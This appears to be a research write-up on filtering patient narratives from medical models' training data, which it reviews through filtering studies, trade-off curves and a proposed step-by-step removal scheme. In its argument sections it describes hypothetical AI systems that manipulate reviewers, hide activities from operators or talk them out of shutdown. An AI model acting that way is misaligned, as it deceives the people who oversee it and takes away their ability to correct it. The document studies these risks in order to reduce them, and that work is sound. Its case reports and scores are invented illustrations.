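# Measuring the trade-off between clinical ability and the ability to model people when patient narratives are filtered from training data

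## Why anyone would train a medical model that knows little about people

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting the next word in a very large body of writing. What it can do depends heavily on which writing its developers chose. Developers who want a model without some dangerous skill can therefore leave out the text that teaches it, and some already do. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data of a model that anyone can download. A few AI safety researchers have suggested also leaving out knowledge of how people think, what they believe and how others can influence them. A scientific system without that knowledge might still be good at science, and it would be poorly equipped to deceive its users.

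This is hard to try in medicine because so much medical writing is about people. In an invented case report, a 58-year-old woman comes to hospital with swollen ankles, and a blood test shows that her kidneys are failing. Her doctors find no infection or blockage. On the fourth day she admits that she has taken ibuprofen several times a day for months. The doctors who write up the case explain that ibuprofen injured her kidneys by blocking the production of prostaglandins, substances that help keep the kidney's blood vessels open. They also record that she kept quiet because her brother had been addicted to painkillers, her family had watched everyone for signs of addiction since, and she expected the doctors to suspect her of it too.

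An engineer could delete the part about the brother and leave the pharmacology untouched. A model trained on thousands of reports cut in this way might be worse at working out what people hide and why, which is the goal. It might also be worse at medicine, because a doctor who has read many such stories asks about painkillers a second time, out of the family's hearing. Measuring how much medical ability is lost for a given reduction in the ability to read people requires some technical tools.

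### How a model learns, and how to keep it from learning something

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous quantity of text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of text, such as medical questions with good answers.

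The quantity that training pushes down is the loss, which is the model's average surprise at the next token. For a text of N tokens,

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{all earlier tokens}).$$

A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the sum, and a token that it gave a probability of one in a hundred adds about 4.6. A low loss on kidney research means that the model predicts such writing well, which researchers often take as a rough sign of knowledge. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, tests knowledge more directly. MedQA-USMLE, for instance, contains clinical questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Small models often score no better than guessing on such exams, so *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also measured the loss on the text of the correct answer, which can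 show a change in knowledge before the number of right answers changes.

Filtering is one of several ways to keep users from accessing an ability. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, sort the options by when the developer acts. The developer can let the ability form and restrict access to it, for example with a second program that blocks dangerous requests. After pretraining, the developer can train the model to refuse or attempt "unlearning", extra training meant to erase the ability. Filtering happens before any of these and is meant to prevent the ability from forming.

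If a model's safety is supposed to rest on its ignorance of people, that ignorance has to be real, which depends heavily on when developers intervene. A model that has learned to refuse requests for manipulative text may still be able to write it. Unlearning often falls short too. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely researchers use the word, points out that many methods called unlearning only make certain outputs less likely, with no guarantee that the result matches a model retrained without the data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that removing an ability from a pretrained model is extremely hard, so it is better to act early. In their experiments, filtering is harder to reverse than unlearning, but not irreversible.

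Here, "filtered training" means training a model on data after the developer has dropped, masked or rewritten chosen content. Dropping the kidney report would remove its pharmacology as well as the information about the brother. Masking would hide selected words, and rewriting would keep a clinical summary.

### The argument for leaving people out

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the fullest case for building systems that know little about people. The essay is about artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. It gives several reasons to avoid "human models", its term for anything inside a system that represents human preferences, approval or thinking.

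One reason is to make the system's work easier to check. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine a system that designs a city's transport network. Its plans look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures, and the city must decide whether to build. If the system doesn't know what people find convincing, a convincing plan is decent evidence of a good plan. But if it has learned what reviewers approve of, some of the plan's appeal may come from that knowledge, so the reviewers' approval is less useful as an independent check.

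A calculation with made-up numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose one candidate plan in ten is good, and reviewers approve 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. The probability that an approved plan is good is then 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. If the system learns what reviewers like and gets 60% of its bad plans approved, that probability falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. The same calculation applies when a hospital asks its doctors to check a model's treatment plans.

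Leaving people out of the training data does not eliminate the problem. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that developers still select for output that looks right when they reject what looks wrong and try again, but consider this pressure weaker because it acts only when developers revise the system.

Their other main reason is that a bug could give a system a goal nobody intended, and the damage it can then do depends on what it knows. A system with a good psychological model of its operators could much more easily hide an activity from them or talk them out of switching it off. Kumar and Garrabrant write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," meaning that a small error in building a system that models people accurately could yield one that uses the models against them. A rule against all reasoning about people would also make supervision easier. An inspector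 who looks inside a system might manage to tell reasoning about kidneys from reasoning about people, but it is much harder to tell whether reasoning about people is helpful or manipulative.

These arguments concerned hypothetical systems far more capable than a medical question-answerer, and their proponents did not claim they were decisive. Milder versions have appeared since. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses narrow systems, including medical ones, whose training on limited data keeps their abilities and therefore their risks small, though it grants that some risk remains. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Skladany wants legislators to ban behavioural economics and neuroscience from training data, including material on loss aversion and on how time pressure affects decisions. He admits that a model might still work out human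 weaknesses from the way people write to each other. Patient stories are that sort of writing, and a ban on textbooks would not remove them. Skladany also allows that medical research might deserve an exception, which concedes that ignorance of people could be a disadvantage in medicine, but he does not estimate how large.

### What the critics reply

One objection is that human oversight itself teaches a model about people. Developers commonly improve a model by having people rate its answers, and a model that learns to earn high ratings learns something about the raters. It learns little about people if the only feedback is whether a diagnosis matched the biopsy, but a good deal more if doctors also judge whether the reasoning was sound and the explanation helpful. In the kidney case, ordinary fine-tuning could therefore partly undo careful filtering done before pretraining. Developers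 could limit this by not having doctors judge the reasoning, but they would lose one of the better ways to catch a model that reaches right answers through bad reasoning. They would be replacing one safety measure with another, and it is far from obvious that this is a good choice.

The other objection is that a system without human models would be less useful, because it needs a lot of information about what people want in order to do it. This applies even to designing a transport network, since people will use it. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that modelling humans may be the best way to perform well on many tasks, and that some human thinking worth copying may carry information about human preferences that is hard to separate out. Critics also expect that developers who avoid human models will lose to developers who don't.

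How much performance a model loses when data about people is filtered out has to be measured, and it surely differs between fields. Theorem proving should lose almost none and marketing nearly all, with medicine somewhere in between. Ibuprofen affects a kidney regardless of what anyone believes, but finding out that a patient takes it depends heavily on people's beliefs. If clinical ability survived the removal of most patient stories, the objection that filtering sacrifices too much performance would be weaker for medicine, and perhaps for other sciences that deal more with bodies than with conversation. If clinical ability collapsed early, the objection would be much stronger. Neither result would settle whether a model that knows less about people is safer.

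### What would go on the plot

The experimenter removes narrative content, which is text that tells a patient's story as a person's experience, with their words, motives, beliefs, feelings, relationships and circumstances. The removal level is how much of this content the experimenter removes from a given model's training data. Clinical ability is how well the model diagnoses, chooses tests and treatments, and answers medical questions, as measured by specified evaluations.

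The filtering is meant to reduce human-modelling capacity, which is a model's ability to represent and use what people believe, want and are like. It has three measurable parts here. Theory of mind is tracking what another person believes, knows or wants, including when the belief is false. For example, the woman's doctors believed for three days that she took no drugs, while she knew that she did. Persuasion is changing what a person believes or does through text or conversation. User modelling is inferring the traits, knowledge or state of the person in the conversation and adapting to them, as when a model recognises that a question comes from a frightened relative. These parts need separate scores because a model can be good at one and poor at another, as the title of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) suggests.

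The trade-off curve has one point per removal level. Its horizontal axis shows the drop in human-modelling capacity relative to the unfiltered model, and its vertical axis shows the drop in clinical ability. The vertical axis is usually labelled "clinical loss", which is different from the training loss defined above. The unfiltered model sits at the origin. Supporters of filtering hope for points far to the right and near the bottom.

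### What researchers have and have not tried

Searches of preprint servers and the web, repeated in early December 2026, found no published experiment that measures this trade-off curve. The broader question is also open. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review, asks whether filtering one domain can have substantial unintended effects on abilities in another, and whether filtering can limit a harmful ability that is closely tied to a useful one.

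The most similar filtering experiments remove medical knowledge and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, filtered it out, and checked that the model still knew biology. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi also tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, and added training steps that push the model away from medical text. Their tests covered medicine, biology and general knowledge, but not theory of mind, persuasion or user modelling. Maiwald and colleagues offer a better template for removing data in steps. They defined nested sets of viral proteins, from all viruses and their close relatives down to influenza A alone, and trained separate models without the wider sets. Each wider filter removes everything the narrower one does and more, which would also be useful in an experiment that filters patient narratives.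 *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) filters discourse by topic, which is closer in spirit to filtering patient narratives, although its topic is AI.

Other researchers have disabled parts of trained models. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) reports that disabling certain internal features makes a model's output less story-like on a five-point scale. It also made more of the output degenerate into repetition (12.7% of texts against 2.1% for one model), although the drop in story-likeness persisted when the researchers excluded those texts. A model that writes less story-like text may still track beliefs just as well, so this is at best a hint. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) is more worrying for anyone who hopes to separate clinical ability cleanly from the ability to model people. It reports that disabling the units most involved in theory of mind also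 hurt performance on entity tracking, which means keeping track of where things are and what state they are in. Reading clinical notes requires this skill in nearly every line, for example to follow which drug was stopped, at what dose and on which day. Nobody knows whether removing stories from the training data would do the same damage.

There is also evidence that medical models already struggle with patients' own voices. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, 2026) took 1,000 exam cases written in a clinician's voice and had them retold with the same facts, in a plain clinical voice and in two voices marked by the patient's social circumstances or culture. All 12 models tested did worse on the marked retellings, by 9.6 percentage points on average. The gap halved when a model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical vignette and then answered from the rewrite. Singh does not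 attribute the gap to voice alone, because the settings used to generate the retellings also differed. These models had no special filtering of patient stories, and a model trained without such stories might do worse still.

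## What a trade-off curve is, and what filtering experiments have shown

Several teams have filtered factual knowledge out of training data. Their experiments show how to read a trade-off curve and how much damage to expect in the abilities a developer wants to keep. Reasoning about people is a different kind of ability and will probably be harder to filter out.

### Dominated points and the Pareto frontier

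Every model in such an experiment is one point on the plot. A point dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. Someone who cares only about those two axes has no reason to choose a dominated model. The Pareto frontier is the set of points that no other point dominates.

The largest models that Glarou and Jaggi trained have 1.03 billion parameters (weights). When biology is the subject to keep, a good method raises medical loss a lot and biology loss only a little. The table shows how much their loss on correct exam answers rose compared with an unfiltered model.

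| Method | Medicine (to remove) | Biology (to keep) | General knowledge (to keep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping medical documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Removing medical tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Dropping documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| Dropping documents, plus training steps against medical text | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

If we plot only medicine and biology, the method in the last row dominates token removal, because it did more damage to medicine and less to biology. The other three methods are on the frontier. But token removal did slightly less damage to general knowledge (0.12 against 0.16), so no method dominates token removal once general knowledge is added as a third axis. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, and a gap that small could easily be noise. Still, whether a method is dominated depends on which abilities the experimenter plots. A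 filter for patient narratives could be a poor way to reduce persuasion but the best available way to reduce user modelling.

The lines in published plots also connect different kinds of points. Some connect models with different amounts of filtering, some connect models of different sizes, and some connect successive stages of a single training run. A clinical experiment needs a line through different amounts of filtering, because only that line shows how much clinical ability a model would lose with a little more filtering.

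### The retained fraction

Test scores need a correction before they go on the axes, because a model that knows nothing still gets some multiple-choice questions right. The retained fraction is the share of above-chance performance that survives filtering:

$$\text{retained fraction} = \frac{\text{filtered score} - \text{chance}}{\text{unfiltered score} - \text{chance}}.$$

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used this measure at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They wanted to remove knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, scored every document for harmfulness, and the team dropped those above a threshold. They drew replacements from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models saw the same number of examples, and pretrained both from scratch.

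Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics from 33.7% to 30.8%. This 2.9-point drop is more significant than it looks because guessing gives 25%. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance, and the filtered model scored 5.8. The retained fraction is 5.8 / 8.7, or 0.67, which means that filtering removed about a third of the measured knowledge.

Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points on each score. If those margins are independent standard errors, the retained fraction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.78. The uncertainty is much larger when the unfiltered model barely beats chance. Suppose a score falls from 27% to 26%, with the same margins, on a test where chance is 25%. The retained fraction is 0.5, but anything from about 0.06 to 0.94 would be plausible. Small models, which are the most practical to train many times, often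 score about this close to chance on medical exams.

Chance can be the wrong baseline. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of the same hazardous-knowledge test. A model could therefore lose all its hazardous knowledge and still use test-taking tricks to score far above the 25% expected by chance, and the formula would count those tricks as retained knowledge. To address this, they discarded questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Multiple-choice tests of theory of mind need the same check.

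Chen and colleagues traced a curve for each of several filters by changing the threshold. Aggressive filtering mainly reduced ability in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the target. At the threshold they chose, no harmless ability dropped significantly. One filter added a second classifier, of the type that had been most accurate on synthetic test documents, yet the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. A high score for sorting documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work, and the only real test is to train a model on the documents it keeps.

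### Removing medicine and keeping biology

Rathi and Radford ran the most detailed of these experiments. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They filtered out medical content, which a developer of medical models would want to keep.

The experiments compared three ways to filter training data. For example, a web page about a footballer's career might contain one sentence about how ibuprofen damaged his kidneys. Document dropping either keeps or discards the whole page. Loss masking keeps the page and lets the model read the medical words, but doesn't train it to predict them. Token removal replaces each medical word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

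Loss masking leaves the text coherent, which helps the model learn from the rest of the page. But the model still uses the masked words to predict what comes after them, and may learn something about them that way. This would be a serious problem with patient narratives. In the kidney case, an engineer could mask the passage about the brother's addiction, but it would still be in the model's context when the model predicts the sentence in which the woman admits to taking ibuprofen. If the passage makes that sentence easier to predict, training rewards the model for representing her reasons for keeping quiet. Token removal prevents this but leaves many gaps in the report.

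To find the medical tokens, Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier that uses the words on both sides of each token, since "virus" may appear on a page about computers. They varied how much it removed, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. They did the same with a classifier for whole documents. For any given rise in medical loss, filtering by token raised biology loss less than filtering by document did, so the token curve dominated the document curve.

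This is because medical text is scattered across documents. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those were medical. Dropping the flagged documents therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and left a lot of medical text in the rest. Case reports mix pharmacology and biography within single sentences, so the argument for filtering units smaller than whole documents should be at least as strong for them.

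Rathi and Radford also tested their 1.8-billion-parameter models on exam questions. After filtering, the models scored around chance on MedQA-USMLE and on MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects. The models also answered open questions that people commonly ask about their health, and another language model judged the answers. The paper's main text reports a tenfold drop in correct answers with token filtering, while a figure caption reports a drop of up to twentyfold. One model trained with loss masking, for example, said that people get botulism from bullying, peer pressure and social media.

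The filter's design helps explain that answer. Rathi and Radford excluded psychology, psychiatry and mental illness from their definition of medicine, so the filter was not meant to remove text about teenagers' troubles. The resulting models had almost no medical knowledge but had still been trained on a great deal of text about people, which is the opposite of what Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind.

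They also found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training than when it began at the start. A developer who removes patient stories only from the fine-tuning data will therefore probably see little effect.

### Effective compute slowdown

Exam scores stop being informative once they reach chance. Rathi and Radford therefore also measured how much training effort filtering had in effect wasted. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training uses. Take a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$, and measure its loss on medical text. Then use a series of unfiltered models of different sizes to estimate $C_b$, the compute at which an unfiltered model has the same medical loss. The effective compute slowdown is

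$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

For the largest models, the slowdown on medical text was a factor of about 30 with document dropping and more than 7,000 with token removal. Both kinds of model scored near chance on the two medical exams, so this difference is mostly not visible in the exam scores.

These slowdowns can be roughly converted into model sizes. Rathi and Radford scaled their training data in proportion to model size, so compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. At a slowdown of 30, a filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters therefore matches an unfiltered model with about 330 million. At a slowdown of 7,000, it matches one with about 22 million. That is smaller than any model in their main series, so the 7,000 figure may depend on extending the trend line past the measured models, and it is safer to read it as "thousands".

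The measure also makes differences look dramatic, because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If the loss of unfiltered models is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$, then

$$\text{slowdown} = \left(\frac{\text{filtered loss}}{\text{unfiltered loss at the same compute}}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With an invented $\alpha$ of 0.05, a 10% higher loss gives a slowdown of nearly 7, and a 56% higher loss gives a slowdown of about 7,000. A slowdown of 7,000 does not mean that the model has 7,000 times less medical knowledge.

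The calculation also needs a body of text on which low loss indicates the ability being measured. Medical research articles work reasonably well for medicine, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for theory of mind. A model's loss on novels depends partly on whether it tracks what the characters believe, but probably much more on vocabulary and style. Slowdown could therefore be a useful measure of lost clinical ability, but the human-modelling axis will have to rely on tests.

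### Wikipedia, dangerous biology and viruses

In other domains, too, filtering has greatly reduced a model's knowledge of the target subject and slightly reduced its knowledge of other subjects. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used filtering to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens. The weak filter dropped only those articles, while the strict filter also dropped articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. The strict filter removed more biology knowledge, but it also did more damage to knowledge of the neighbouring subjects because it had deleted their articles.

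Both filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on culture, history and geography. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so a model that skipped biology spent more of them on everything else. The same effect could easily occur in a clinical experiment. If textbook pages replace deleted patient stories, clinical scores may rise because of the textbooks, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that the stories didn't matter.

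Shilov and colleagues also tested an alternative called gradient masking. A gradient is the adjustment to the weights that training calculates from an example. Their method keeps the biology articles but uses their gradients to update only a small, reserved part of the network, which the developer sets to zero after training. For any given loss on other subjects, this removed more biology than either filter. It slowed training on general knowledge by 6% according to the paper's introduction, and by 5% according to a later section. The paper measured only losses because the models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

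O'Brien and colleagues worked at a larger scale, with models of 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training text. They wanted to remove biology that could help someone build a weapon, so they flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a technical list. The strong filter dropped every flagged document, many of them harmless. This removed 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter differed only in the final stage, where it kept flagged documents that a classifier judged harmless. Filtering reduced the models to chance on a harder version of the hazardous-knowledge test, in which the model cannot compare the options. They observed no overall loss of unrelated abilities, although EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account of the same work, mentions a slight decline on a broad exam with the strong filter.

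Experiments from 2026 confirm that filtering has a larger effect on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering changed the loss on other proteins by at most 0.008 at any size, while the gap on viral proteins grew with model size. When tested on predicting how mutations affect a protein, the filtered models improved with size 99% as much as the unfiltered models on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar widening gap in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. It also extends gradient masking to a network with a detachable module for each sensitive domain, so that one training run yields models with different sets of abilities. In principle a hospital could attach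 a module trained on patient stories for conversations with patients and detach it for research, but nobody has tried this.

Larger models show larger effects partly because they start with more ability to lose. In the mutation test, filtering caused a statistically significant drop only in the two largest protein models. In the largest, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for over three quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences, and it was also the family that the unfiltered models predicted best. If a small budget limits the clinical experiment to a model that is poor at theory of mind before any filtering, removing patient stories will seem to have no effect, even though it might affect a model large enough to be useful.

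### What carries over to patient stories

The methods carry over well. An experimenter can pretrain models from scratch, hold the amount of training fixed, vary how much data the filter removes, and plot the unwanted ability against the wanted one. It is much less clear whether the encouraging results will also hold.

All these experiments removed content that is fairly easy to recognise. Documents about dangerous viruses contain technical terms that are rare elsewhere, which is why filtering with a word list worked so well for O'Brien and colleagues. Reasoning about minds has no such vocabulary. For example, a history book may report that a general retreated because he thought a bridge had fallen, when it was still standing. A model can learn something about false beliefs from that sentence, but a classifier trained to find patient stories would be unlikely to flag it. Similar sentences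 appear in software manuals, court reports and sports pages.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for knowledge that is precise and comes from a small subset of documents. They contrast such knowledge with propensities, such as a tendency to produce toxic text, where other teams had found that filtering sometimes left models easier to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes filtering as apparently more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Theory of mind is neither precise nor learned from a small subset of documents. It is probably better described as a skill than as knowledge or a propensity, and the filtering experiments provide little evidence about skills.

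Roland and colleagues provide a small piece of evidence from text closer to patient stories. They trained 26-million-parameter models on children's stories sorted into 48 topics and left out a few topics, including "a deadline or time limit". The filtered model predicted deadline stories as well as the unfiltered model did after 65% of its training, presumably because it had learned most of what it needed from the other stories. This measure compares stages of one training run, so it is not the same as Rathi and Radford's slowdown, and the models are tiny. Even so, 65% is far more than one part in 7,000. Patient stories share most of their language with other stories, so removing them will probably have an effect closer to that of removing deadline stories than to that of removing medical text.

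Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related weakness in their method. Their classifier finds tokens related to medical knowledge as a proxy for the tokens that make a model better at medicine. This proxy worked for medicine but could fail badly for theory of mind, because the most instructive text may be novels and arguments on internet forums, with case reports contributing very little. They suggest choosing data by its measured influence on an ability, which would be a better approach here if it were practical. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists a more general open question, which is whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has classified as harmless.

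The lack of a special vocabulary also undermines an unexpected benefit of filtering, which is that filtered models can learn more easily which questions to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. Models trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Their explanation is that such a model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A developer might similarly want a medical model to refuse requests for help with pressuring a patient, but the words in those requests would all be familiar to the model.

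Filtered models can also get missing information from the conversation. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage before each question, their filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. Patients describe their own fears and families when they talk to a medical system, so a model trained without patient stories would still encounter them in use. This would reduce the loss of clinical ability, but it would also give the model information it could use to influence that patient. How well it could do so depends on its ability to model people, which is hard to remove by filtering.

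The filtering experiments give mixed evidence about how much removing patient narratives would reduce clinical ability. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, biology loss rose about a third as much as medical loss, both with document dropping and with token removal. The side effect on clinical ability could be larger, because narrative and clinical content share the same case reports and are harder to separate than biology and medicine. But most clinical facts also appear in textbooks and guidelines, and removing a good deal of redundant text seems to do models little harm. A more likely problem is too little change in the ability to model people, which is plotted on the horizontal axis. If the rest of the training data comes from a general web corpus, deleting every patient story in it may barely affect that ability. To produce a measurable change, an experimenter may have to remove text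 about people from the whole corpus, or start from a corpus that contains little besides medicine.

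## What counts as narrative, and how to remove it in steps

Before removing patient narratives, an experimenter needs a rule for which words to delete. Narrative content, as defined earlier, is text that tells a patient's story as a person's experience. This definition combines story form, meaning events told in chronological order and often from somebody's point of view, with mental content, meaning statements about what people believe, want and feel. Either can occur without the other. A filter could leave chronologies of illness alone if models learn about people mainly from mental content, but deleting every mention of fear will achieve little if they learn mainly from story form.

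### Story form and mental content

Measurements of ordinary training data suggest that the two are fairly separate. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) scored about 13 million three-sentence passages from an open collection of web pages, books and forum posts on features such as how much a passage dwells on a character's thoughts and how firmly it is set in a particular time and place. Scores for inner perspective, emotion and thought had an average correlation of 0.75. Event density belonged to a different cluster, along with conflict and changes in a character's condition. Grounding in time and place had a slight negative correlation with the mental scores (-0.23).

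Pages about crime and law, for instance, scored high on conflict and low on inner perspective. The reverse also occurs, as in one forum post from the collection whose writer wants a design that symbolises growth and can't decide on one. The post is full of wishes and doubts but describes no events.

A single score for "narrativity" would hide this difference. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* averages three ratings from 1 to 5, for agency (people who experience and respond to events), event sequencing and world building. A dry chronology rated 1, 4 and 4 would get the same average as a page of someone's worries rated 5, 2 and 2. The paper also offers some evidence that models separate these qualities. Disabling features linked to agency or event sequencing had a somewhat larger effect on the matching quality of generated stories, but this pattern did not hold for world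 building.

To find out which one matters, an experimenter could train four models, each on a different version of the same clinical cases. The table illustrates this proposed design with the case of the woman who hid her ibuprofen. The wording and theory-of-mind scores are invented.

| | With mental content | Without mental content |
|---|---|---|
| Story form | "She expected the doctors to suspect addiction, so she kept quiet until the fourth day." Score: 70 | "She took ibuprofen for months. On the fourth day she told the doctors." Score: 58 |
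| List form | "Patient's belief: doctors will suspect addiction. Doctors' belief: patient takes no drugs." Score: 66 | "Drug: ibuprofen, several times daily. Disclosure: day four." Score: 56 |

The effect of mental content is the average difference between the columns, and the effect of story form is the average difference between the rows:

$$\text{mental content} = \frac{(70-58)+(66-56)}{2} = 11, \qquad \text{story form} = \frac{(70-66)+(58-56)}{2} = 3.$$

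Given these scores, a developer should delete the beliefs and keep the chronologies, provided that the clinical scores did not fall as steeply. The design also measures how much mental content and story form interact. Mental content adds 12 points in story form and 10 in list form, an interaction of only 2 points.

*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) gives a reason to expect a larger interaction. It argues that fiction is valuable training data partly because it traces how a psychological experience leads to an action and then to social consequences. A list of beliefs omits the consequences, while a bare chronology omits the experience. If models learn mostly from the whole chain, removing either part would have much of the effect of removing both. The paper's argument is about fiction and isn't based on an experiment, but the four-model comparison would test it.

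### Statements that are both medical and mental

Filtering is difficult because some statements about a patient's mental state are also clinical evidence. A man's certainty that his neighbours are poisoning his water is a belief, but it may also be the main symptom of a psychosis. Doctors learn about pain mostly from the patient's report, so "eight out of ten, worse when lying down" works much like a measurement. "She halved the dose because she feared dizziness" describes a motive, and it also explains why a blood test found too little of the drug. Psychiatrists have little evidence other than statements like these.

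One possible rule, proposed here and not an established standard, classifies each statement by two criteria. The first is whether it attributes a belief, wish or emotion to someone, and the second is whether deleting it would change the diagnosis, tests or treatment. The filter first deletes statements that meet only the first criterion. At a higher removal level, it also deletes statements that meet both, which the experimenter counts separately. The filter keeps sensations such as pain and nausea as symptoms. The delusion and the fear of dizziness both meet both criteria.

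The size of this overlap largely determines how bad the trade-off is. If it is small, a filter can remove most mental content with little loss of clinical ability. Two doctors should therefore sort a sample independently, because they will surely disagree about some statements. The experimenter should also report psychiatry separately from the rest of medicine.

Psychiatric descriptions can also lose much of their account of a patient's mind and still look complete. Oren, Hertz-Palmor and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations*, had 11 language models write 16,500 short descriptions of invented patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. A cognitive formulation is a therapist's account of how a particular person's thoughts and habits keep a disorder going. The study had three conditions:

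- **Full:** the model received the patient's demographic details, including the type of trauma and a severity score, along with statements in the style of patients' self-reports. It also received a diagram of how the patient's memories, triggers, conclusions, sense of threat and coping strategies affect one another.
- **No formulation:** the model received the details and the statements, but no diagram.
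- **Zero-shot:** the model received only the demographic details.

Two doctors rated 330 of the descriptions without knowing which condition each came from. Coverage of the official diagnostic criteria was 85% to 100% in all three conditions. But a sense of current threat appeared in 86% of full descriptions and 19% of zero-shot ones. Negative appraisals, the damaging conclusions patients draw about themselves and the world, fell from 85% to 40%. A clinical test that checks only for the disorder's symptoms would miss nearly all of this loss.

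Oren and colleagues did not filter any text or train a model on the results, so the study cannot show what a model would fail to learn. The zero-shot condition also still contained some mental content because the writing models added it. The diagnostic criteria include avoidance and negative thoughts, so even a bare list of symptoms is partly about the patient's mind.

Their results also suggest that explanations deserve separate attention. A language model acting as judge found 75% of the intended causal links in the full descriptions, 34% when the writing model had the patient's statements but no diagram, and 30% when it had neither. Statements about what a patient thinks therefore added very little explanation of how those thoughts affect one another. A filter that keeps "she halved the dose" and "she feared dizziness" but deletes the "because" between them may remove a lot of information,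 even though it deletes only one word.

### One patient in six versions

The following ladder is a proposal for removing narrative in steps, and its patient is invented. Carbamazepine is a drug that prevents epileptic seizures.

> Mrs K., 61, had been seizure-free for four years on carbamazepine, 400 mg twice a day. In January she began looking after her newborn grandson. She was terrified that the tablets would make her dizzy on the stairs with him in her arms, so she halved the dose. "I wasn't going to drop that baby," she told the nurse. She didn't tell her daughter, for fear that her daughter would find another sitter, and her daughter still thought she was taking every tablet. In March she had two seizures in a week. Her blood carbamazepine level was 3 mg/L, below the usual range of 4 to 12.

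Each row of the table starts from the version above it and lists only the new losses.

| Version | What remains of the passage | Clinical facts lost | Facts about minds lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything | None | None |
| Quotations and emotion removed | "She halved the dose to avoid dizziness while carrying her grandson. She kept it from her daughter to avoid losing the job, and her daughter still thought she was taking every tablet." | How anxious she was, which might itself need treatment | Her terror and her own words |
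| Motives and relationships removed | "In January she halved the dose. In March she had two seizures in a week." | Why she halved it, and that she carries a baby on the stairs | Her motives, the secret and her daughter's false belief |
| Third-person clinical prose | "A 61-year-old woman with epilepsy, seizure-free for four years, had two seizures in one week. Her carbamazepine level was 3 mg/L, consistent with partial adherence to 400 mg twice daily." | How much she took, and since when | That she chose to take less and did not simply forget |
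| Fixed schema | "Age: 61. Sex: female. Diagnosis: epilepsy. Drug: carbamazepine 400 mg twice daily. Adherence: partial. Seizures: 2 in March. Drug level: 3 mg/L (low)." | That the missed tablets explain the low level | Almost nothing is left to lose |
| Coded events only | Codes for epilepsy, a carbamazepine order, the passage of time, a seizure and a low drug level | That she missed any tablets, unless someone entered a code for it | The last hint that her behaviour mattered |

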